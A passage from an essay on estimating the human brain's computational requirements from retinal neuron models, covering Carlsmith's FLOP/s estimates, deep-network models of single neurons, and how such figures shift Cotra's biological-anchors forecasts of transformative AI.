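| Hodgkin-Huxley model, every 0.1 ms | 1.2 million | about 10¹⁷ |

A ReLU (rectified linear unit) leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, like the units in Baccus's network. The Hodgkin-Huxley model uses differential equations to describe the currents that flow through a neuron's membrane. Eugene Izhikevich's model reduces such equations to two and still reproduces many known firing patterns. Carlsmith's table also includes much higher estimates, such as 10²¹ FLOP/s for a deep network that Beniaguev and colleagues fitted to a detailed simulation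 of a cortical neuron.

The table has no row for the LNP model. A row for it would cover only the curve and the random draw, because the synaptic budget already includes the sum. At the rough allowance of 20 FLOP per bin used above, these two steps would take 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s with 10-millisecond bins and 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with 1-millisecond bins. Both figures are well within Carlsmith's range for firing decisions, 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

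Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOP per arriving spike for learning and calls this one of his largest uncertainties. An LN model with fixed weights provides no evidence about how much compute learning needs. He guesses that the remaining signalling mechanisms, such as hormone-like messengers that diffuse between cells, add little, and he keeps 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s as the overall range.

### Four rows in a table of successes

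Carlsmith uses LN models as evidence that simple models of the firing decision are good enough. He lists 17 results in which a model predicted the behaviour of neurons with some success, and four of them used LN models. These four are a 2001 study by Keat and colleagues, the mouse studies by Nirenberg and Pandarinath and by Bomash and colleagues, and a 2016 talk by Markus Meister. All four concern the retina, although Keat and colleagues also modelled the next relay on the way to the cortex. Neither Chichilnisky's 2001 fits nor the coupled GLM of 2008 is on the list. For the macaque retina, Carlsmith instead lists an earlier model by Pillow and colleagues, which adds up its input until a threshold triggers a spike, and the primate network of Batty and colleagues.

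The scores in the table need the same care as other retinal scores. For Meister's talk, Carlsmith records a correlation of 80% with the response to a natural movie, where repeats correlated at 85–90%. A correlation of 0.8 corresponds to 64% of the variance, or 71–75% of the explainable variance if both figures refer to single repeats. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Markus Meister, September 24, 2019*, Meister said that current retinal models explain about 80% of the variance for natural scenes. If he meant total variance, the correlation would be about 0.89. The two 80% figures aren't interchangeable, and they may describe different models.

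The LN rows are a minority of the table, but they provide evidence that many of the other rows lack. Several models of cortical cells predict the response to a current injected into the cell body, which bypasses any processing in the dendrites. Others predict the output of a more detailed simulation, which may itself be wrong. A ganglion cell responding to a movie receives its input through real synapses and dendrites, so a model that predicts its spikes well has captured their effect, however complicated they are. Carlsmith makes this point, but adds that some prominent forms of dendritic computation don't occur in the retina.

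Per recorded cell, the full LN filter takes 2 × 10⁷ FLOP/s, more than a Hodgkin-Huxley neuron. But it also replaces the circuit that feeds the cell. Baccus estimated that the retina has about 100 million input cells, 10 million intermediate cells and 1 million output (ganglion) cells, or about 110 upstream cells per ganglion cell. Divided among those cells, the full filter takes about 180,000 FLOP/s per cell and the separable filter about 4,600, both well below Hodgkin-Huxley. The LN models' successes therefore support the claim that Hodgkin-Huxley detail is unnecessary, but only to the extent that their predictions are accurate.

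Carlsmith draws a cautious conclusion from the table because he had not examined most of the studies in detail. He also notes that researchers have an incentive to present results favourably and that a list of successes leaves out the failures. He compares neuron models to a program that predicts the volume, common sounds and turn-taking of a conversation. Such a program might predict a good deal but still be unable to produce a meaningful sentence.

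The table is one of several reasons Carlsmith judges that Hodgkin-Huxley models of every neuron would be "overkill". He also sees little evidence, apart from the work of Beniaguev and colleagues, that computation in dendrites makes a dramatic difference. Artificial networks perform complex tasks with very simple units, and it often matters little which nonlinear curve those units use. Finally, he has the impression that many computational neuroscientists, perhaps most of those with a positive view on the question, would agree with him. The LN rows contribute to the first reason, and his judgement could stand without them.

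### The retina as a functional estimate

The retina also has a more direct role in Carlsmith's report, but there he sets LN models aside. The functional method starts from a calculation by the roboticist Hans Moravec. In Moravec's experience with robot vision, detecting an edge or a movement in a small patch of an image took about 100 calculations. He assigned one patch to each fibre of the optic nerve and allowed ten detections per second:

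10⁶ fibres × 100 calculations × 10 per second = 10⁹ calculations per second

Carlsmith considers this incomplete because the retina does more than detect edges and motion. For a newer estimate, he wanted models fitted to natural stimuli. He chose deep networks because they predict responses to such stimuli better than LN models and GLMs do.

For Baccus's network, Carlsmith uses the 2,500-cell figure, rounded to 10⁷ FLOP/s per cell, which gives 10¹³ FLOP/s for a million ganglion cells. For the recurrent network of Batty and colleagues, he estimates about 10⁵ FLOP per 0.83-millisecond bin, or roughly 10⁸ FLOP/s per cell, which gives 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for the retina. If one calculation is about one FLOP, these totals are 10,000 and 100,000 times Moravec's.

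The tenfold difference between the two networks may come more from how Carlsmith divided their compute among cells than from the retina itself. He was unsure how to divide the recurrent network's compute, so he assigned all of it to one cell. If he had done the same with Baccus's network, his estimate for the retina would have been 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s instead of 10¹³. He says he has no clear idea how to choose the number of cells.

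A million LN models would take 2 × 10¹³ FLOP/s with full filters and 5 × 10¹¹ with separable ones. So even the simpler models, run on this input, need hundreds of times more computation than Moravec's figure. This is partly because Moravec estimated the computation for two useful visual operations, whereas these models reproduce spike trains.

Another calculation gives a figure in between. Baccus suggested that a model of the whole retina could use something like one unit per cell, each consisting of a linear filter and a threshold. Carlsmith cites a count of about a billion synapses in the retina. If each unit kept a running record of the past, it would have to process only the current activity of its inputs. Two operations per synapse 100 times a second would then come to 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s. Baccus's fitted network has no such record. Its first layer reprocesses the last 400 milliseconds of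 the picture in every time bin, and that layer accounts for about 95% of the operations for a single cell.

Carlsmith suspects that the deep networks use more computation than the retina's job requires. Researchers chose the networks' sizes without showing that smaller networks would fail. He also notes that an image classifier running ten times a second needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, half as much as Baccus's network, although it processes a larger colour image and sorts it into a thousand categories. The network-based estimates exceed much of his mechanistic range when scaled to the whole brain, but for these reasons he treats them as only weak evidence that the brain needs more computation.

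### What the retina researchers told Carlsmith

In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor E.J. Chichilnisky, January 23, 2020*, Chichilnisky placed the best models somewhere between LN models and detailed biophysics. He thought each cell probably does something more complicated than an LN model, but that one needn't model every ion channel to reproduce the computation. He knew of nobody in the field who thought such detail strictly necessary, but added that nobody had proved whether it is.

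He was also more cautious about retina models than the best scores might suggest. His laboratory had recorded about 500,000 ganglion cells and 50 billion spikes, and he thought even this might not cover the range of possible stimuli. Researchers could not yet reproduce every spike in every condition. He thought an adequate model was possible, but that it might have to be a neural network that nobody understands.

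Baccus was more optimistic that small networks could work, given unlimited data on how the cells respond, and saw no need to simulate dendrites or ion channels. Three layers might not be enough, because spikes in the dendrites of some retinal cells could require five. But his laboratory had not found that extra layers improved its predictions. He thought that adding a few nonlinear mechanisms from biology could make the network simpler.

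Meister also favoured single-point models for the retina, but acknowledged that one point is too few for some cortical cells, whose outermost dendrites behave differently from the rest of the cell. Two points capture this fairly well and only double the computation. He expected adaptation to add little computation, because a model with three variables gets the retina's adjustment to light about 80% right.

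All three made their case largely from the retina, where simple models have done best. Meister said he begins with the simplest explanation and adds to it when the evidence requires it. Other neuroscientists whom Carlsmith interviewed started from the complexity of the biology and asked what one could safely leave out. Eric Jonas thought active dendrites could conceivably raise the requirement by one to five orders of magnitude over a model that only adds up its inputs. Experiments haven't yet settled which starting point is right, so the experts' estimates partly reflect where they place the burden of proof.

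### Carlsmith's conclusions

Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain, and he puts the chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is required at under 10%. Both estimates assume the right software, which he stresses may be very hard to create. Chichilnisky similarly told Carlsmith that the hard part is working out how to organise the software, not obtaining the hardware.

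A sufficient amount of compute can be far more than the minimum. Carlsmith compares the problem to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which gives a number sufficient to build a bridge, though a better design might need fewer. He also checks the mechanistic method by applying it to a computer chip, the V100 graphics processor, which has about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors and runs at about 10⁹ cycles per second. Someone who didn't understand the chip might count one FLOP per transistor per cycle and estimate 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, but it actually performs about 10¹⁴. Counting synapses and spikes could similarly overstate the brain's requirements, but it could also understate them if the models leave out something essential.

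Carlsmith acknowledges that his numbers are loose. He trained in philosophy and is not a neuroscientist, and he suspects that the way he found his experts favoured people sympathetic to low estimates. His ranges for synapses, firing decisions and learning are similar, but he did not derive them independently, so their agreement does not confirm them. He began with one FLOP per arriving spike and then observed that adding one or two orders of magnitude would cover many of the complications he knew about.

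## Scaling from retinal cells to a brain, and from a brain to a forecast

The most direct way to estimate a brain's compute from a single cell's is to multiply by the number of neurons. A separable LN filter takes 5 × 10⁵ FLOP/s and a full one takes 2 × 10⁷, so 10¹¹ neurons would take 5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s with separable filters or 2 × 10¹⁸ with full ones. The first figure is near the top of Carlsmith's range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, and the second is well above it.

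This multiplication counts the same work many times. A ganglion cell's filter already accounts for the work of the roughly 110 cells upstream, so giving each of those cells its own filter would count the circuit's computation about a hundred times. Dividing each filter's FLOP/s among all the cells it covers gives a total of only about 5 × 10¹⁴ or 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for 10¹¹ neurons. The overcount would be worse in the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, because a filter from the eye to a cortical cell would repeat the work of the many stages in between.

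### From one retina to a whole brain

Carlsmith avoids the overcount by starting with the compute for the whole retina and multiplying it by how many times larger the brain is. That factor depends on how size is measured. In the table, the LN column applies his scaling factors to a million separable LN models, a calculation he did not make. The other two columns give his own results in FLOP/s.

| Basis | Brain relative to retina | Separable LN models | Baccus's network | Batty's network |
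|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 10³–10⁴ | 5 × 10¹⁴–5 × 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁶–10¹⁷ | 10¹⁷–10¹⁸ |
| Energy use | 4 × 10³ | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 4 × 10¹⁶ | 4 × 10¹⁷ |
| Mass or volume | 4 × 10³–10⁵ | 2 × 10¹⁵–5 × 10¹⁶ | 4 × 10¹⁶–10¹⁸ | 4 × 10¹⁷–10¹⁹ |
| Synapses | 10⁵–10⁶ | 5 × 10¹⁶–5 × 10¹⁷ | 10¹⁸–10¹⁹ | 10¹⁹–10²⁰ |

The estimate varies 200-fold between the least and most compute-intensive models in the table, and can vary 1,000-fold with the basis for scaling. Moravec's much lower figure for the retina gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵ calculations per second for the brain, depending on that basis.

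Some of the spread comes from poor measurements. Moravec put the weight of the retina at 0.02 grams, while the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar put it at 0.4 grams. Scaling by neurons and scaling by synapses also give different results because, on the counts Carlsmith uses, a retinal cell has about ten synapses on average and a brain neuron has 1,000 to 10,000. Synapses are the better basis if most of the computation goes into adding up inputs, while neurons are better if most of it goes into determining whether the cell fires.

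Moravec preferred to scale by mass and volume, because the retina's neurons are unusually small and tightly packed. Anders Sandberg, who has studied whole-brain emulation, objected that the retina and the brain are structured too differently to compare that way, and preferred to scale by neuron count. Moravec also suspected that evolution had packed more computation into the retina than into average brain tissue, because vision is so important to survival. If so, scaling up from the retina overestimates the computation the brain needs.

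### Is the retina a good guide to the cortex?

All of these factors depend on the assumption that a piece of brain computes about as much as a comparable piece of retina. Baccus gave Open Philanthropy several reasons to think the two are similar. Neuroscientists have found that many computations they had attributed to the cortex happen first in the retina. Both tissues probably produce sparse, efficient representations and adjust to the changing statistics of their input. Both also have a few types of input cell and more types of output cell. But he said only "maybe" on whether neurons in the two would take similar amounts of compute to model.

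Chichilnisky told Open Philanthropy that the retina provides "a very reasonable null hypothesis" for the brain. In his experience, discoveries about the retina are repeated in the brain 20 to 40 years later, as happened with the importance of different cell types. He also saw no reason why some types of neuron should be radically simple and others radically complicated. He acknowledged that a retina expert is biased towards this view, and said the data "aren't in" on how much detail a retinal model needs.

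This argument supports the LN model less than it might seem to, because if the retina is a guide to the cortex, the model's failures on natural scenes in the retina suggest that it may fail in the cortex too.

The cortex also differs from the retina in ways that could raise the compute required. A cortical neuron can have tens of thousands of inputs. Baccus pointed out that adding a connection to a model is easy, but that it isn't clear whether researchers could fit a model with that many inputs in the same way. That would mainly make the model harder to find rather than harder to run.

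Baccus thought feedback might be the trickiest difference. Signals pass through the retina mostly in one direction, whereas cortical regions constantly send signals back to one another. This could produce oscillations in which a millisecond matters, and a model that averages over 10 milliseconds would blur them. With 1-millisecond bins, the full LN filter would need ten times as many weights to cover the same 400 milliseconds and would have to run ten times as often, so its compute would rise a hundredfold, to 2 × 10⁹ FLOP/s. The separable filter's compute would rise only about elevenfold, because it would still sum each frame just once. He expected that a model could track timing without simulating detailed biophysics.

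Computation in dendrites could also raise the estimate. In Carlsmith's example, a neuron adds 1,000 inputs and applies one nonlinear function to the sum. At one FLOP per addition and ten per nonlinear function, this takes 1,010 FLOP. If ten dendritic branches each add 100 inputs and apply a nonlinear function, and the cell body then does the same with the ten results, the total rises only to 1,120. Because dendrites form a tree, the branches can't outnumber the inputs, so the increase can't exceed about elevenfold.

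That limit assumes the model processes every input at every time step. Carlsmith's own synaptic budget counts FLOPs only for spikes that arrive. If 1,000 inputs each spike once per second, an average of one spike arrives per millisecond, which takes one FLOP. If 100 branches each need even one FLOP every millisecond, the compute required rises a hundredfold. Carlsmith thinks dendrites are probably the largest uncertainty in the compute needed for firing decisions.

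### Which circuits get modelled

Researchers model the circuits they have access to, such as the retina, where an experimenter can control the input exactly and record from the output cells. If other circuits lack simple models because their neurons are more complicated, then the successfully modeled circuits are a misleading sample of the brain.

Carlsmith thinks the difference in access is a plausible alternative explanation. It is hard even to identify the relevant inputs and outputs deep in the cortex. Failure to model a circuit also doesn't necessarily mean that the circuit requires a lot of compute. Stephen Larson, who works on simulating the worm *C. elegans*, told Carlsmith that no model had yet captured even half of the biological behaviour of its nervous system, though computing power does not seem to be the main obstacle.

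Some models have also succeeded outside the senses. Dong Song and colleagues reported in 2007 that they could use recorded input spikes to predict spikes in part of the rat hippocampus, a region involved in memory, with about 95% accuracy. Simple models of a circuit of about 30 neurons in the crab's stomach reproduce the rhythms that drive its muscles. But Eve Marder, an expert on that circuit, said that most models cannot reproduce its smooth transitions from one rhythm to another. Testing the models only on steady rhythms would not have revealed this failure.

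### A deep network for one simulated neuron

Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, studied the step from synapses to spikes, which light-to-spike models skip. They used a detailed simulation of a layer 5 pyramidal cell from rat cortex, a large neuron with elaborate dendrites, so they knew every input and every spike. They trained artificial networks to predict the cell's output millisecond by millisecond.

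They started with an easier target, an integrate-and-fire neuron, which adds up its inputs into a total that leaks away over time and fires when that total crosses a threshold. A network with a single hidden unit was enough to predict its spikes. The unit took a weighted sum of the last 80 milliseconds of input and passed it through a nonlinear curve, so it was essentially an LN model with synapses in place of pixels. The network's AUC, the probability that it scores a random millisecond with a spike higher than a random millisecond without one, was 0.997. An AUC has to be very high to be useful here because spikes are rare. A network that wrongly predicted a spike in only 0.2% of silent milliseconds would still add about two false spikes per second.

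The pyramidal cell was much harder to fit, and ordinary fully connected networks did not fit it well. The network that succeeded had seven layers of 128 channels each and reached an AUC of 0.991. According to *In the Spotlight*, published by the researchers' own institute, ELSC, modeling a single cortical neuron took around 600 to 900 artificial ones.

Most of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, which sit at excitatory synapses. The current through them lasts tens of milliseconds and depends on the local voltage, and therefore on which neighbouring synapses are active. So an input's effect depends on where and when other inputs arrive, which a single weighted sum can't represent. When Beniaguev and colleagues removed the NMDA currents from the simulation, a network with one hidden layer of 128 units could match the cell.

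Carlsmith calculated the compute needed to run the seven-layer network. Its first layer takes 1,278 × 35 × 128, or 5.7 million, multiply-and-add steps per millisecond, and the other six take 3.4 million. At two FLOP per step, that is about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s for one neuron and 2 × 10²¹ for 10¹¹ neurons. Skipping silent synapses wouldn't reduce the total much. If each synapse received one spike per second, it would eliminate nearly all the first layer's computation, but the other six layers would still take about 7 × 10⁹ FLOP/s per neuron.

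Carlsmith treats this as suggestive but not strong evidence for a high figure. Beniaguev and colleagues themselves thought a smaller network might be enough. They also aimed to predict the exact voltage and every spike at millisecond precision, and the brain may not need either. Their target was itself a simulation, which might contain irrelevant detail or leave out something important.

They proposed the more direct test of teaching a real neuron a task that such a network can do, such as recognising handwritten digits. Paul Christiano, a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, was very sceptical that one neuron could do this. Carlsmith adds that predicting something may require a powerful computer even if the thing itself lacks that computer's abilities. Forecasters, for example, use supercomputers to predict hurricanes.

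### Smaller models of the same neuron

A smaller network was enough, as suspected. Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, matched the same simulated cell to the same standard of accuracy with about 53,000 adjustable parameters, compared with about 10 million in Beniaguev's network. A second version needed about 8,000.

In their model, each incoming spike leaves a trace that fades. A small network with one hidden layer combines these traces with the cell's current state to update about 20 memory values, which fade at different rates. A weighted sum of these values gives the probability of a spike. The 8,000-parameter version first adds up the inputs from neighbouring synapses, as a stretch of dendrite might. Much of the saving probably comes from the memory values, because with them the model doesn't have to reprocess its past input every millisecond,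 whereas Beniaguev's network did.

If each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition per millisecond, the two versions need roughly 10⁸ and 1.6 × 10⁷ FLOP/s per neuron, or about 10¹⁹ and 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for 10¹¹ neurons. These are rough conversions from parameter counts, but they suggest that the figure of 2 × 10²¹ resulted far more from the type of network than from the neuron.

Even the smaller model is more complex than an LN model. Predictions became significantly worse when Spieler and colleagues removed the hidden layer, and accurate predictions required 10 to 20 memory values. So the LN form is wrong for this cell, but the right form may not require an enormous amount of compute. The smaller model happens to need about as much compute as a full LN filter for one ganglion cell. Using it for every neuron would still take about twenty times the compute at the top of Carlsmith's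 range.

### How the brain figure enters biological anchors

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, used an estimate of brain compute to forecast transformative AI, AI with an impact like that of the Industrial Revolution. She estimated how much computation training such a system would take with the methods of 2020, and then when a developer could afford it. Her central estimate for the brain was 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. She assumed the AI system would need ten times as much, because human designs tend to be less efficient than nature's.

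She reasons from synapses, not from LN models or their fit to the retina. She told Filan (2021), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, that each synapse fires about once a second and performs one to ten FLOP when it does. The brain has at least a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses, so computation inside neurons doesn't dominate the total as long as a neuron uses no more than a thousand times as many FLOP as a synapse.

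The choice of neuron model matters to that last condition, which limits each neuron's firing decision to about 1,000 to 10,000 FLOP/s. The curve and random draw of an LNP model, at 20 FLOP per bin, take 2,000 to 20,000 FLOP/s depending on the bin length, which is roughly at the limit. A Hodgkin-Huxley neuron takes 1.2 million FLOP/s, far above it. The success of LN models therefore indirectly supports one assumption in Cotra's estimate. She relied on Carlsmith's survey of possible sources of extra computation, most of which he found not too plausible.

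Cotra has six anchors, each a different guess about how much training is needed. The lifetime anchor is the simplest. It multiplies the brain's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s by the 10⁹ seconds, or about 32 years, that a person takes to reach peak productivity:

10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ s = 10²⁴ FLOP

Cotra thinks this is too low, partly because AI systems need far more data than people do, and raises the median to about 10²⁷.

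Three neural-network anchors carry most of the weight. They use the formula

training FLOP = F × H × K·P^α

F is the computation the system performs per subjective second, the time in which it takes in as much as a person does in one second. H is the horizon length, the amount of experience needed to tell whether a change to the system made it better or worse. P is the number of parameters, and K·P^α is the number of training examples, with α around 0.8. The short, medium and long versions differ in H, which ranges from one second to about 32 years.

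The genome anchor uses the same formula but sets P to the number of bytes in the human genome. The evolution anchor adds up the computation in all animal nervous systems since the first neurons.

### If neurons cost a thousand times more

Giving every neuron the smaller model of Spieler and colleagues would put the brain at about 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, so an estimate of 10¹⁸ instead of 10¹⁵ is not far-fetched. That change would raise the lifetime anchor a thousandfold. It would raise the neural-network anchors much more, because Cotra assumes that a system performing more computation also has more parameters, which require more data. Training compute under these anchors therefore grows as the brain's FLOP/s to the power 1.8, so the same change would multiply it by about 250,000.

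| Anchor | Weight | Median training FLOP | With neurons 1,000 times dearer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 10²⁷ | 10³⁰ |
| Short horizon | 20% | 10³¹ | 3 × 10³⁶ |
| Genome | 10% | 3 × 10³³ | 3 × 10³⁶ |
| Medium horizon | 30% | 3 × 10³⁴ | 8 × 10³⁹ |
| Long horizon | 15% | 10³⁸ | 3 × 10⁴³ |
| Evolution | 10% | 10⁴¹ | 10⁴¹ to 10⁴⁴ |

The last column is a rough calculation from Cotra's formula. The remaining 10% of the weight covers the possibility that training takes more compute than any anchor predicts. The result for the evolution anchor depends on whether worm neurons also need more compute, because Cotra bases that anchor on nematodes.

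The weights on the anchors might also change. Cotra doubts the lifetime anchor partly because it implies that companies could already have trained a transformative system cheaply, and they had not. She therefore cuts off the low end of the distribution, which raises the median further, to about 10²⁸. At 10³⁰ that objection would be much weaker, so a higher compute estimate per neuron would raise the lifetime anchor and also make it more plausible.

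The brain estimate would rise a thousandfold only if all the compute attributed to each neuron rose that much. If only the firing decision needed more compute, going from 100 FLOP/s for a ReLU to 100,000 FLOP/s, the estimate would rise from 10¹⁵ to about 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, because synapses account for most of the original total.

### Yudkowsky's objection and later forecasts

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, argued in 2021 that the whole method was flawed. According to Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, he distrusted the anchors and expected a new approach to AI to make the calculation irrelevant. He thought that if existing methods were going to pay off only in the 2050s, people would probably discover something better first. On this view, a more accurate estimate of the compute needed to match a neuron would do little to improve the forecast.

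Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, replied to sceptics more generally in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. Although he accepted most of the specific weaknesses that critics had raised, he valued the method for setting limits on the date. This is a reasonable defence, but the limits still depend on the estimate of the brain's compute. If matching a neuron took far more compute than Cotra estimated, a late limit based on that estimate could be too early.

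Cotra's model gave a probability of about 15% for transformative AI by 2036 and a median around 2050, as she recalls in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022). By 2022 her own median had moved to 2040. The 2022 post *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* adapted her model and got a median of 2036 for when enough training compute would be available. Tom Davidson's 2023 version added the possibility of AI speeding up its own development, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

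Astral Codex Ten traces the main error to algorithmic progress, the rate at which better methods reduce the computation needed for a given result. Cotra had assumed about 30% a year, but the later estimate was 200%. Over ten years, the difference compounds to a factor of about 4,000. Because of this and smaller errors, effective compute, which combines hardware and better methods, grew 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. With the newer numbers, Davidson's model gives 2030. The retrospective finds no new paradigm of the kind Yudkowsky expected, but concludes that he was basically right to expect AI before 2050.

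Faster growth also makes the estimate of compute per neuron matter less. If training required 250,000 times as much compute, growth of 3.6-fold a year would take almost ten years to cover the increase, and growth of 10.7-fold a year would take a little over five. Both figures assume constant growth, but Cotra's model eventually limits both spending and the fall in hardware prices.

Some forecasters now look at how long a task AI systems can complete, which researchers can measure without knowing how much computation a neuron performs. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures team, a forecasting group, guessed that AI would have to handle tasks of a few weeks to a few months before it could seriously speed up its own development. According to the retrospective, however, a brain-sized system with a horizon of hours to days is still the most plausible anchor, and using it alone would barely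 change the estimates of Cotra's model.
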